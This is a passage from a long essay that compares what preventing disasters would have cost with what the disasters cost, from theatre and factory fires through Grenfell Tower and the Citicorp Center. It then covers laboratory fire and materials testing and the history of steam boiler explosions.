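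On 30 December a fire spread from the stage during a matinee and killed about 600 people. Many of them died in a crush at doors that opened inwards or had unfamiliar locks. If each life is valued at about $10 million, the deaths alone would come to $6 billion. The owners paid almost none of the cost. Ganssle reports that 30 civil suits were settled for $750 each, a total of $22,500, and that the courts dismissed the rest.

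There is no reliable figure for what it would have cost to make the theatre safe. Sprinklers were available. Ganssle says that as many as 150 theatres had them by 1905, and that they cut the cost of a fire by 93%. A door that opens outwards costs about the same as one that opens inwards if the builder hangs it that way from the start. The largest expense might have been delay, since the theatre would have lost its Christmas season if it had stayed closed until it met the rules.

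After the Iroquois fire, Chicago's mayor closed the city's theatres within days, and the council passed stricter rules within weeks. Carl Prinzler, a businessman who had a ticket for the performance but did not go, helped invent the panic bar, which opens a door when people push against it. Panic bars protect people only if somebody keeps them in working order. Ganssle notes that 48 people died in a Dublin disco in 1981 because someone had chained the panic bars shut. The Iroquois had broken existing rules, so better enforcement might have done more good than a better code.

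The Triangle Shirtwaist Company made blouses on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York. A fire there on 25 March 1911 killed 146 workers, most of them young women. One ninth-floor staircase door was locked, the fire escape collapsed, and the fire department's ladders were too short to reach the workers. A factory fire in Newark, New Jersey, had killed about 25 people four months earlier, and New York's fire chief had warned that many buildings in his city were just as dangerous.

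The owners kept the door locked so that workers had to leave by another exit, where a watchman could search their bags for stolen goods. At the trial, Isaac Harris, one of the owners, agreed that the stolen goods had been worth no more than $25. Leaving the door unlocked might have cost the owners more than that, because the lock may have deterred other thefts. An unlocked door also would not have saved everyone. Still, the cost of leaving it unlocked was clearly tiny compared with the 146 lives lost, which would be valued at $1.46 billion today.

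The owners, however, may have come out ahead financially. A jury acquitted them, and in 1914 they settled with 23 families for $75 each, a total of $1,725. Their insurers are reported to have paid them about $60,000 more than the losses they could prove. The fire is an extreme example of an externality, because nearly all the harm fell on people who had no say over the door.

In June 1911, three months after the fire, New York State set up a commission to investigate factories. Over the next few years the legislature passed dozens of laws, including rules on fire drills, exits and sprinklers. Ganssle thinks this happened partly because reformers had already taken up the cause of workers' safety and politicians thought it would win them votes. That seems right, because the Newark fire had exposed much the same dangers but led to nothing comparable in New York.

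### Grenfell Tower, 2017

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the building's exterior cladding and killed 72 people. Contractors had installed the cladding during a refurbishment that finished the year before. Each panel had a layer of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium.

The government had known about this danger for years. The public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick traced the warnings back to the early 1990s in its final report, published in September 2024. In 2001 a wall with similar panels burned violently in a test done for the government, but officials did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. In 2009 a fire in another London tower block, Lakanal House, killed six people.

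The manufacturers also knew a lot that their customers did not. Arconic made the panels, which installers could rivet flat or fold into hanging trays called cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic's own fire tests showed that the panel performed much worse as a cassette. The inquiry found that the company deliberately concealed the extent of this danger from 2005 until after the fire.

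The inquiry made similar findings about two insulation manufacturers. Celotex put fire-resisting boards into the wall it built for a 2014 test, then left them out of its description of the wall when it marketed the product. Kingspan kept relying on a 2005 test after changing its product, although later tests of the new version had gone badly. A landlord who took safety seriously and read every certificate could still have bought a dangerous wall, whereas the people who controlled the door in the Triangle factory could see that it was locked.

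The amount saved by using cheaper cladding on Grenfell Tower is uncertain by more than £100,000, even with invoices, emails and sworn witnesses. The landlord had planned to use zinc panels. According to Inside Housing's *‘We will be quids in’, Rydon manager says in email*, the main contractor, Rydon, told the landlord that switching to aluminium would save £293,368 with cassettes or £376,175 with the other type of fixing. The cladding subcontractor, Harley Facades, had given Rydon estimates of £419,627 and £576,973. The Independent's *Grenfell contractor ‘misrepresented cheap cladding price to pocket the difference’, inquiry hears* quotes a Rydon manager's suggestion to the inquiry that the company "took some of the savings for themselves". Harley later realised that its own estimates were too high by a six-figure sum.

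The figure also reflects the price of zinc, not of fire safety. Newspapers reported after the fire that panels with a fire-retardant core would have cost about £2 more per square metre, or perhaps £5,000 for the whole tower. But in government tests that summer, a wall with those panels failed when the insulation behind them was plastic foam and passed when it was mineral wool. A safe wall would therefore have added more than £5,000 to the cost, but nobody has established exactly how much.

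The FIA, the British fire industry's trade association, summarised a count by the *Guardian* that put the cost of the disaster at £1.17 billion, nearly 4,000 times the cladding saving. Estates Gazette's *Financial cost of Grenfell disaster reaches £1.2bn* lists the main items. The local council had spent or budgeted £481 million, including new homes for survivors, and the government £291 million in connection with the site. The inquiry had cost £170 million, the police investigation £60.5 million, and Arconic's lawyers and advisers £35 million. The count also includes a £150 million compensation payout in April 2023. The total only approximates the loss to society, because the council still owns homes it bought and the count includes nothing for the 72 lives lost beyond the compensation.

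The ratio of 4,000 means that the zinc would have been worth buying for this one tower if the chance of such a fire was above one in 4,000. But nobody in 2014 could have known that Grenfell Tower would be the one to burn, so a fairer calculation includes the other towers with dangerous walls, which are comparable to the 990 warehouses that did not burn. MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026), a monthly release from the housing ministry, estimates that 3,100 to 3,700 residential buildings in England at least 18 metres high have or had unsafe cladding. If each had saved £293,368, the total saving would have been between £0.9 billion and £1.1 billion. The one disaster cost £1.17 billion, so the ratio falls from nearly 4,000 to between 1.1 and 1.3.

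This calculation is rough because the savings on other buildings may have been much smaller, one major fire is a poor basis for estimating how often such fires happen, and valuing the deaths at $10 million each would raise the loss by about half. But the calculation shows how much of the original ratio came from looking only at the tower that burned.

The calculation also leaves out the largest cost, which is making the other buildings safe. For residential buildings over 11 metres high in England, MHCLG's latest central estimate, from March 2025, is £15.1 billion, with a range of £11.8 billion to £22.7 billion. It covers both completed and future work, and replaces the £16.6 billion in the National Audit Office's *Dangerous cladding* (2024). MHCLG expects the government to pay £8.9 billion of the £15.1 billion, with developers, social landlords and others paying the rest.

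MHCLG now estimates that 5,900 to 7,400 buildings over 11 metres are affected, so the average bill is roughly £2 million to £2.6 million per building, several times what Grenfell's landlord expected to save. Even if the saving on each building had been as large as at Grenfell, the fire and the repairs together would cost about eight times the total saving. The multiple is probably higher, because most of the buildings are smaller than Grenfell Tower and the saving on them would have been smaller.

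The £15.1 billion is what England has decided to spend in response to the fire, not the damage the fire did, and some of the work may cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. But a builder choosing cladding in 2014 should still have counted this spending, because a fire in one tower was always likely to make people demand the removal of the same material from others. This is the same problem as the hundred buildings with a shared flaw, but with thousands of buildings.

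In December 2018, eighteen months after the Grenfell Tower fire, the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres high in England. The Building Safety Act followed in 2022. Fixing existing buildings has taken much longer. By the end of July 2026, owners had completed the work on 1,833 of the 4,697 buildings that MHCLG was monitoring, or 39%. They had completed it on 478 of the 516 tall buildings with panels like Grenfell's.

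Parliament is only now considering a general legal duty to fix the remaining buildings. HCR Law's *The New Building Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill of 14 October 2026 that would give those responsible twelve months to assess a building after the bill becomes law, and would punish deliberate failure to act with up to two years in prison. That month, MHCLG's *More people protected as government acts to make more homes safe* (2026) announced a plan to make the manufacturers of unsafe cladding and insulation contribute to the cost.

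### The Citicorp Center, 1978

The Citicorp Center is a 59-storey tower in New York, completed in 1977. Its outer columns stand at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, and large diagonal braces carry the wind loads to them. In 1978 its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, became convinced that a strong storm could bring it down.

A student's question about winds that strike the corner of the building led LeMessurier to look again at the wind tunnel results. The city's building code required engineers to consider only winds that hit a face squarely, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). LeMessurier also discovered that the builders had bolted the joints in the braces instead of welding them, according to a case study by Whitbeck and Plosky (2006).

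*Citicorp Center engineering crisis*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that William LeMessurier, the building's structural engineer, found a 40% increase in the wind load and a 160% increase in the load on the bolted joints. The load on the joints can rise so much more because the wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, and the bolts hold only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts hold 25. If the wind's pull then rises by 40% to 140, they must hold 65, which is 160% more. A safety margin that depends on two large forces cancelling out can disappear quickly, even if it looks comfortable against the total load.

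Welders secretly strengthened the joints at night while people kept using the offices by day. On 1 September 1978, before the work was finished, Hurricane Ella approached New York and then turned away. The public learned about the repair only in 1995, from an article by Joe Morgenstern in the *New Yorker*.

The reported cost of the repair ranges from about $4 million to $8 million or more, based on the recollections of people involved rather than on published accounts. The cost of a collapse is also a guess. If it had been $1 billion, an $8 million repair would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of a collapse was above 0.8%. LeMessurier thought a storm strong enough to topple the tower would come about once in sixteen years if a power cut disabled the machine that reduced its sway, and about once in fifty-five years if the machine kept running. Even the lower risk, about 1.8% a year,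 would have justified the repair within the first year.

But those odds may have been badly wrong. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019), NIST researchers Park, Duthinh and colleagues used modern wind tunnel data to calculate the forces in a very similar tower. They found that corner winds were less demanding than face winds, with peak forces in each leg 20 to 30% lower. In the braces they examined, face winds used 72 to 82% of the available strength, while corner winds used 53 to 61%.

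In a later article, *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh explains how LeMessurier probably reached the opposite result. He seems to have treated a corner wind as two face winds blowing at full strength together, which would double the force in some braces. That would be right only if the strongest gusts hit both faces at the same instant, which they don't. Computers in 1978 could not follow all the loads from moment to moment, so engineers had to simplify. Duthinh is still surprised by this simplification, because LeMessurier had consulted Alan Davenport, a wind engineer who had developed methods for handling this kind of randomness.

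The new analysis seriously challenges the usual story but does not prove that the tower was safe. Park and colleagues had no complete set of blueprints, so they had to choose the sizes of the beams and columns themselves. They also left out the neighbouring buildings. Duthinh has since addressed that omission with the original wind tunnel tests, which included those buildings and showed that face winds produced the larger overturning forces.

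The study has a bigger gap, since it examined columns and braces but not the bolted joints that caused the alarm in 1978. Duthinh calls the doubled stresses the major reason for the repair but not the only one. Engineers Ireland reports that some of LeMessurier's close collaborators thought the building had more defects than the *New Yorker* described. Today's American standard is also more cautious than the NIST calculation. Duthinh notes that it requires designers to combine the wind loads on two faces, each at 75% of its full value. A brace stressed equally by both winds would then have to bear 1.5 times the force caused by wind on one face.

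So the danger was probably smaller than LeMessurier believed and may have been very small. His decision was still reasonable on the evidence he had. But if there was no real danger, the repair prevented no collapse, and people cited his response to a false alarm as a model of foresight for more than twenty years after the *New Yorker* article.

The case led to no new rule. Engineers Ireland finds it curious that LeMessurier never tried to change the city's code, which by his own reasoning was dangerously lax, and that he released neither the internal report on the structure nor the wind tunnel tests. Without them, other engineers could not check whether his tower had the weakness or whether their own towers shared it. A public inquiry after a collapse would probably have checked both.

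### How far six cases can go

The prices of prevention in these cases are of very uneven quality.

| Case | Price of prevention | Basis for the price | First rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1666 | Unknown | None | 5 months |
| Pemberton Mill, 1860 | Probably small | Guess about inspecting the columns | 17 years, and mostly about other dangers |
| Iroquois Theatre, 1903 | Unknown | None | Weeks |
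| Triangle factory, 1911 | Perhaps $25 in thefts, for one door | An owner's testimony | Commission in 3 months, then laws over several years |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | About £300,000 for zinc; a safe wall may have cost less | Contractors' estimates | 18 months for new buildings |
| Citicorp Center, 1978 | About $4 million to $8 million | Recollections | None |

Grenfell is the only case in which someone recorded a price before the failure, and that price was for a different choice. The other cases have either no figure or one that comes from testimony or was estimated after the cause was known. Estimates made after the cause was known are almost certain to be too low, because they cover only the precaution that would have worked, and not the others that would have seemed just as sensible at the time.

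Ganssle gives a cleaner example from outside the six. The owners of the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas refused to spend $192,000 on sprinklers, and after a fire in 1980 they paid $223 million in legal settlements, nearly 1,200 times as much. Fire marshals had asked for the sprinklers before the fire, so identifying this precaution did not require hindsight. However, the ratio doesn't account for hotels that also refused and never had a fire.

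For that reason, we cannot tell from these cases whether prevention pays on average. Grenfell's ratio fell from thousands to little more than 1 when the other towers were included, then rose to about eight when the cost of repairing them was added. This calculation was possible only because MHCLG has estimated how many buildings have unsafe cladding. For the older cases, there is no similar count of theatres with disconnected standpipes or factories with locked doors. We also cannot tell from the cases whether the new rules worked. No accidental fire has since destroyed as much of London, but the city's streets, water supply and firefighting changed as well as its walls.

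These cases are better evidence against the claim that nobody could have known. In London, Chicago, New York and at Grenfell, somebody had identified the danger before the fire. Most of the people who knew either could not act or had little to lose if it went wrong. Charles II could not make the city pull down its houses, a fire captain could not keep a theatre closed, and Arconic was selling panels to people who would never see its test results. Ignorance of the particular flaw seems to have been the main problem only at the Pemberton Mill, where a simple inspection could have revealed it. More research alone would not have prevented the other four disasters.

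Precautions taken without publicity are seldom recorded. The Citicorp repair became famous only because a journalist heard about it seventeen years later, and doubts about it emerged only because NIST researchers re-examined the calculations.

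## Laboratory tests of materials and of fire resistance

At the Pemberton Mill, drilling a few holes would have shown that some columns were dangerously thin. Engineers can find many other weaknesses only by loading or heating a part until it fails. In a laboratory they can do this without hurting anyone, so they don't have to choose between protecting everything in advance and waiting for a disaster. The town with the warehouses faced a bill of $12 million or $13 million, depending on whether it acted early or waited. If a $100,000 experiment had revealed the one fault that mattered, the town could have corrected it everywhere for a total of only $3.1 million, including the experiment.

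But somebody has to think of the right experiment. In the nineteenth century, engineers usually learned which one they needed from an accident.

### Iron under moving trains

On 24 May 1847 a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke under a passenger train, and five people died. Its engineer, Robert Stephenson, had used cast-iron girders and added wrought-iron bars to strengthen them. Cast iron is strong when squeezed but weak when pulled, and it snaps instead of bending. On the day of the accident, workmen had spread stone over the deck to stop cinders from setting the timbers alight, which made the bridge heavier.

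Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse* reports that the girders sagged by up to 2.5 inches in the middle when the foundry tested them. But the foundry used a stationary load, left out the stone and oak beams, and did not account for the load pressing on one side of each girder. Painters working under the finished bridge measured 3 to 5 inches of movement as trains passed. Stephenson apparently never heard how large this movement was. The National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester* reports that the engineer William Fairbairn had warned him more generally about the problems of cast-iron girders a few months before construction.

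That August the government set up a Royal Commission on the use of iron in railway structures. Its experimenters built a machine that bent cast-iron bars repeatedly. Bars bent a third of the way to their breaking point survived 10,000 bends without losing strength, but bars bent halfway snapped in fewer than 900. If full-size girders behaved the same way, a girder with a safety factor of 2 under the heaviest trains would fail within about a month with thirty such trains crossing it each day. The commissioners thought it prudent to make cast-iron beams strong enough to carry six times their greatest load.

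The commissioners also ran a loaded carriage over a pair of light bars. The bars sagged 0.6 inches when the carriage stood still and 1.5 inches when it crossed at 30 miles an hour. On real bridges, however, they found that speed increased the sag by only about a seventh, so an engineer who relied on the laboratory result alone would have greatly overestimated the effect of speed.

In its 1849 report, the commission condemned girders of the Dee type but advised against laws on the form and proportions of iron structures. Engineers kept putting plain cast-iron girders under railways, and several of these also broke, including one at Norwood Junction in London in 1891.

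The cause of the Dee girder's failure is still uncertain. The National Transport Trust thinks repeated bending probably started a crack at a sharp corner. *The Dee Railway Bridge Disaster of 1847* (An Engineer's Aspect, 2009) quotes the engineer Henry Petroski, who thought the wrought-iron bars squeezed the top of the girder until it buckled sideways. If Petroski was right, the commission's tests on simple bars could not have reproduced the failure, although they revealed a real danger to other bridges.

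Engineers took much longer to find out how well wrought iron withstood repeated loads. In 1864 Fairbairn, in *Experiments to determine the effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and long-continued Changes*, complained that nobody had reliable information on this for bridges and girders. He loaded a wrought-iron girder about a million times with up to two-sevenths of its breaking load, and it survived. When he raised the load to two-fifths, it broke after about 5,000 more loadings. A safety factor of 3.5 was therefore enough for this girder, while 2.5 was too low, but one girder is weak evidence for a general rule.

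After several years testing iron and steel for a Glasgow shipbuilder, David Kirkaldy opened a commercial testing works in London in 1866. His hydraulic machine could pull, squeeze or bend full-size parts with a force of about a million pounds. Customers could use the service to check a manufacturer's claims without building their own laboratory.

After the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed under a train in 1879, Kirkaldy tested parts of it for the investigators, according to the Open University. He found that the iron was reasonably strong. But the lugs, the cast-iron projections that joined the bracing to the columns, failed at about 20 tons, far below what engineers had expected. The bolts concentrated the force on a small area of each lug, an effect that a test on a plain bar of the same iron would not have shown.

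### Liberty ships and brittle steel

In January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while moored in calm water in Portland, Oregon. American shipyards were then rapidly building welded merchant ships, including about 2,700 cargo vessels known as Liberty ships. A government board of investigation later examined the record of 4,694 welded merchant ships and found cracks in 970 of them. Eight ships were lost, and 26 people died.

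At Cambridge, the metallurgist Constance Tipper showed that the ships' steel became brittle in the cold, though many people had first blamed the welders. Welding did make the consequences worse, because a crack could run from plate to plate through a continuous hull, whereas in a riveted ship it often stopped at the edge of a plate. Cracks also started at the sharp corners of hatches.

The ordinary strength test was a poor guide to this danger because it pulls a smooth bar slowly at room temperature, and steel that turns brittle near freezing can do very well under those conditions. The Charpy test is more revealing. A heavy pendulum swings down and breaks a small notched bar, and the height it reaches afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Repeating the test at lower temperatures shows at what temperature the steel turns brittle. When the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner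 of NIST, tested plates from broken ships, plates in which cracks had started generally absorbed less energy than plates in which cracks had stopped.

In the 1950s, researchers led by George Irwin at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed a way to calculate when a crack will run. For a crack through a wide plate, the quantity that matters is

K = σ√(πa)

where σ is the stress pulling the plate apart and a is half the length of the crack. The crack runs when K reaches the toughness of the steel, which a laboratory can measure. Take a plate with a stress of 100 megapascals and a toughness of 50, in the matching units. It can tolerate a crack about 16 centimetres long. If cold weather halves the toughness, the limit drops to 4 centimetres, although the steel may be just as strong in a pulling test. A safety factor based on strength alone would not register the change.

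The United States had good reason not to hold back the ships until someone understood the cracks. Fewer than one in 500 of them were lost this way, and the Allies badly needed ships to replace those that submarines were sinking. But shipbuilders could have tested notched bars of ship plate before the war, without delaying any ships, using the method Georges Charpy had described in 1901.

### The standard furnace test

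Resistance to fire is harder to test than resistance to a steady load because fires vary. Early laboratories chose their own conditions. *Fire Protection History Part 34.00* (Building Code Resource Library, 2011) reproduces the rules for a British test in 1905, in which a loaded floor had to endure four hours of fire and then five minutes of water. The fire had to reach 1,800°F but stay below 2,200°F, so peak temperatures could differ by almost 400°F between tests.

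American engineers published a tentative common specification in 1917 and then proposed it for final adoption. It set the furnace temperature for each moment of the test, according to *Fire Protection History Part 248.00* (Building Code Resource Library, 2014).

| Time from the start | Furnace temperature |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,000°F (538°C) |
| 10 minutes | 1,300°F (704°C) |
| 30 minutes | 1,550°F (843°C) |
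| 1 hour | 1,700°F (927°C) |
| 2 hours | 1,850°F (1,010°C) |
| 4 hours | 2,000°F (1,093°C) |
| 8 hours | 2,300°F (1,260°C) |

The laboratory builds a specimen, such as a column, a wall or a piece of floor, and leaves it to dry. If the part will carry weight in a building, the laboratory puts it under a similar load. Technicians then light the gas burners and adjust them so that the furnace temperature follows the standard curve until the specimen fails.

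A column fails the test when it can no longer hold up its load. A wall or floor must also keep the fire on one side. Under the current American standard, it fails if flames or hot gases pass through and ignite a pad of cotton, or if the far side heats up by more than 250°F (139°C) on average. Some specimens must also withstand a jet from a fire hose. The fire-resistance rating is the time the specimen withstands the test, usually rounded down to a standard figure such as one or two hours.

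A two-hour rating is a way of comparing one wall with another, but it doesn't mean that a wall will last two hours in every fire. The test furnace keeps getting hotter, whereas a real fire eventually runs out of fuel and cools.

### The column tests of 1917 and 1918

City codes differed on how to protect columns. For the same grade of building, one city might require 2 inches of covering and another 4. Ingberg, Griffin and colleagues (1921), in *Fire Tests of Building Columns*, thought that real fires could not settle the matter because too many of their conditions were unknown. Two groups of fire insurers and the Bureau of Standards shared the cost of labour and materials for a large set of experiments. The experiments used a furnace in Chicago at Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation that insurers had helped to set up.

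The experimenters ran 106 tests between June 1917 and December 1918. In 91 of them they heated a column under a load of about 100,000 pounds until it collapsed or had lasted eight hours. In the other 15 they heated the column for up to an hour and then turned a hose on it. They collected stone, clay and gypsum from the main producing regions, because materials with the same name might behave differently.

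| Column | Time to failure | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bare steel | 11 to 21 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Bare cast iron | About 34 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Bare timber, with metal caps | 35 to 50 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Steel with one layer of cement plaster on metal lath | 1 hour 8 minutes to 1 hour 24 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Steel in 2 inches of concrete made with flinty gravel | 1 hour 47 minutes | 1 hour |
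| Steel in 4 inches of concrete made with flinty gravel | 3 hours 41 minutes | 2½ hours |
| Steel in 2 inches of concrete made with limestone or limy gravel | 5 hours 28 minutes to 7 hours 16 minutes | 4 hours |

Timber lasted longer than bare steel, even though it burns. Steel conducts heat quickly and weakens as it gets hot. In the timber columns, damp wood beneath the charred surface stayed below about 100°C until shortly before failure. The columns gave way at the top, where metal caps carried heat into the wood.

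The type of stone in the concrete mattered more than the thickness of the covering, and the strength of the concrete made little difference. The experimenters covered steel columns of the same kind with either 4 inches of flinty gravel concrete or 2 inches of limy gravel concrete. The thinner covering lasted 1 hour 47 minutes longer. A code that specified only the thickness would have made one owner pay for twice as much concrete as another and get less protection.

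Small details of construction mattered too. Of two similar columns with a double layer of the same clay tile, the one with wire mesh in the joints lasted 4 hours 36 minutes, while the one with wire tied around the outside lasted 1 hour 34 minutes. Thicker tile did not reliably help. In two comparisons, the 4-inch tile failed sooner than the 2-inch tile.

The hose tests gave some reassurance about bare cast iron. The experimenters heated two columns until they glowed, then sprayed each with water for a minute. Neither cracked, and the next day each bore more than five times its working load. But both had been cast upright. In the columns the foundry had cast on their sides, the core had shifted and left one side thinner, as at the Pemberton Mill.

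Ingberg and colleagues set each rating at about two-thirds of the time the columns had survived, a safety factor of 1.5. They allowed this margin because results for similar columns had sometimes varied by 30% or more, some ratings were based on a single test, and they expected work on building sites to be less consistent than in a laboratory. The size of the margin was partly a matter of judgment, because they had too few duplicate tests to measure the full variation.

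### How many hours a building needs

The column tests showed how long a covering would last in the furnace, but not how long a fire in an office or a warehouse would burn. Simon Ingberg, who had directed the column tests for the Bureau, wanted to measure this too. Investigators could judge roughly how hot a fire had been from which metals had melted in the ruins, but they could tell little about how long it had stayed hot. Ingberg also thought that uniform rules would make owners of lightly furnished buildings pay for too much protection and leave buildings full of combustible material with too little.

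NIST's *Test of the Severity of Building Fires* describes fire tests in two single-storey buildings put up for the purpose, one 4.9 by 9.1 metres and the other twice as long and twice as wide. They were filled with furniture, shelves and discarded government records, which were set alight and left to burn out. The window openings were adjusted to make the fires as severe as possible, and the temperature was measured at 35 to 40 points in the small building and 100 in the large one.

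To compare these fires with the furnace, Ingberg plotted temperature against time for each and measured the area under the line, above a chosen base temperature. If a fire had the same area as one hour in the furnace, he counted it as a one-hour fire. From ten tests, published in 1928, he found that 10 pounds of combustible material per square foot of floor (49 kilograms per square metre) corresponded to about one hour. The equivalent furnace time rose roughly in proportion to the amount of material up to 30 pounds and three hours, then more steeply, reaching seven and a half hours at about 60 pounds.

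An office of 300 square feet might hold 1,200 pounds of wooden furniture, 2,400 pounds of paper and 900 pounds of wood in the floor and trim. The total is 4,500 pounds, or 15 pounds per square foot, for which Ingberg's rule gives about an hour and a half, so columns with a two-hour rating would be enough. If the tenant turns the room into an archive and the total rises to 18,000 pounds, or 60 pounds per square foot, the same columns could fail long before the fire burned out.

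Laboratory tests made it possible to spend less without giving up safety. In a 1930 letter introducing its *Recommended Minimum Requirements for Fire Resistance in Buildings*, the Department of Commerce acknowledged that builders had sometimes used too much protective material in some places and too little in others. *Fire Protection History Part 244.00* (Building Code Resource Library, 2014) reprints an argument that two hours of fire resistance was enough for the main structure of an office building, when a committee had specified four. The Eurocodes' single factor for all variable loads causes similar waste.

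Ingberg recognised that comparing areas was a rough method. With a base temperature of 300°F, one hour at 1,800°F has the same area as two hours at 1,050°F. But a hot surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the hotter fire would radiate about five times as much heat per minute and two and a half times as much in total. *Fire Load, Fire Severity, and Fire Endurance* (1970), a review of later research, notes that Ingberg knew ventilation was important but did not treat it as a separate variable. Later researchers, starting with Fujita in Japan, showed that the air supply and the shape of the room also affect how a fire burns.

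Standards bodies nonetheless adopted Ingberg's work, model codes included it, and local governments wrote it into law. NIST reports that the American fire death rate fell from 9.1 per 100,000 people early in the twentieth century to 1.6 by the late 1990s. Sturdier buildings probably helped, but so did sprinklers, smoke alarms and safer heating, and the national figures don't show how much each contributed.

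### Hose couplings after the Baltimore fire

The Great Baltimore Fire of February 1904 burned for about 30 hours and destroyed more than 1,500 buildings. Fire crews came by train from Washington, Philadelphia and New York, but many could not connect their hoses to Baltimore's hydrants because the screw threads did not match. It is unclear how many buildings the extra water would have saved, since the wind was strong and the fire was already large when the crews arrived.

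Solving this problem did not require new science. Fire chiefs had called for a standard coupling as early as 1873, after a great fire in Boston. Following the Baltimore fire, the Bureau of Standards surveyed the country's couplings and found more than 600 sizes and variations. In 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, adopted a standard with a 2½-inch opening and 7½ threads per inch.

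Most big cities did not switch to the standard. In 2004, Momar Seck and David Evans of NIST found that only 18 of the 48 most populous American cities had hydrants that met it. Out-of-town crews had the same difficulty in the 1991 Oakland Hills fire because Oakland's hydrants had 3-inch outlets.

A city that replaces its hydrants pays the whole cost, but benefits only if its neighbours use the same thread and it has a fire too big for its own crews. Adapters, which have a different thread at each end, are much cheaper and provide most of the benefit if every engine carries the right ones, so the slow adoption of a standard thread may have been partly sensible. In Oakland, however, many crews did not have the right adapters with them.

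### What tests miss

Laboratories usually test one part or assembly at a time, but buildings combine them. Ten kinds of cladding panel, ten kinds of insulation and five ways of fixing them make 500 possible walls. At $50,000 a test, testing them all would cost $25 million, and manufacturers might change a product before the work was finished. Designers therefore have to infer how most walls will behave from tests of a few. These inferences can be badly wrong. In tests after the Grenfell Tower fire, the same fire-retardant panels passed with one kind of insulation and failed with another.

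Structures also behave differently from isolated parts. A hot column expands and can take on some of the load from its cooler neighbours. Ingberg and colleagues estimated, but did not measure, that this would seldom add more than 20% of the normal floor load to an interior column.

A fire rating applies to the product and workmanship tested. *Fire Resistance of Hollow Load-Bearing Wall Tile*, by Ingberg and Foster, describes tests of narrow wall sections in which the results depended on the clay, the design and how hard the manufacturer had fired the tile. Some sections had only minor cracks in a few tiles, while others collapsed after little more than two hours. A builder who buys a cheaper tile or leaves out the mesh can therefore put up a wall that looks like the tested one but fails much sooner in a fire. An inspector can't detect this once plaster covers the wall.

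Tests also give manufacturers a target. A company may improve its product until it passes, as the test is meant to encourage, or find a specimen that passes without making the product safer, as Celotex did before Grenfell. Results can mislead even when nobody has manipulated the test. In 1973 the US Federal Trade Commission accused plastics companies of marketing foams as "self-extinguishing" on the basis of laboratory tests on small samples, although larger quantities could burn fiercely in a room. The companies settled and agreed to pay for research into better tests.

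The hardest problem is a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The Dee girders held a stationary load, and wartime ship plate was strong at room temperature. Repeating either test would have made engineers more confident in the wrong conclusion. Furnace tests also miss a danger, because they measure how long a structure stands and not whether people can get out. A higher rating for the columns of the Iroquois Theatre or the Triangle factory would not have saved the people trapped inside.

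## Accident records of steam boilers in Britain and the United States

Researchers need accident records to learn how often boilers fail in use and whether a law helped, because laboratory tests can show only how a boiler fails. Steam boilers are a good subject because explosions were frequent and hard to overlook, and because Britain and the United States regulated boilers at different times and in different ways.

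### Why high-pressure boilers burst

James Watt's steam engines worked at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but Watt opposed it because he expected the boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this history as a lesson for software engineers in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She thinks Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam delayed its use in England. Watt also had a business to protect, and Trevithick accused him of exaggerating the accidents.

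High-pressure engines suited the Mississippi and Ohio rivers, where steamboats had to be light enough for shallow water and powerful enough for strong currents. Their boilers worked at 50 to 125 psi at first and at more than 200 psi by the mid-1850s, according to Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*. A typical boiler was a cylinder of wrought iron about 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick. The pressure inside stretches the metal of such a cylinder with a stress of

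stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

At 100 psi the stress is 100 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 8,400 psi. Suppose the iron can bear 50,000 psi, but a row of rivet holes halves its strength. The boiler then has a safety factor of about 3, which falls to about 1.5 at 200 psi. If part of the shell overheats at that pressure and loses half its remaining strength, the factor drops to about 0.75 and the boiler bursts.

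Steamboat boilers overheated easily. Hot gases passed through the boiler in metal tubes called flues, which were covered by only about an inch of water, compared with 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that refilled the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat stopped at a landing, while the fire kept boiling the water away. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Once the shell tore, the pressure fell and the remaining water, far above its normal boiling point, flashed into steam. Bernhardt compares the energy in a cubic foot of water at 60 to 70 psi with that in a pound of gunpowder.

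Early designers could calculate little of this in advance because nobody had measured how much strength boiler iron lost when it was hot. They also expected operators to be careful, but many had little training, and some weighted down the safety valve, which was meant to release excess steam, to get more power. Explosions also destroyed much of the evidence of their cause.

In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, the British boiler engineer Edward Marten collected reports of 1,046 explosions since 1800 that killed 4,076 people. He could not classify the cause of 397. Of the rest, he attributed 22% to wear and corrosion, 21% to excessive pressure, 19% to bad construction or neglected repairs, 18% to the collapse of internal tubes and 18% to low water or similar overheating, so no single safety device could have prevented most of them.

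Even so, a British parliamentary committee had drawn up sensible precautions by 1817. It was responding to a fatal explosion in London in 1815, when a cast-iron boiler burst because one side was too thin, a flaw much like that in the columns of the Pemberton Mill. The committee recommended wrought-iron boilers, inspection, testing, and two safety valves that would open at a third of the test pressure. Parliament did not adopt the recommendations.

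### The Franklin Institute experiments

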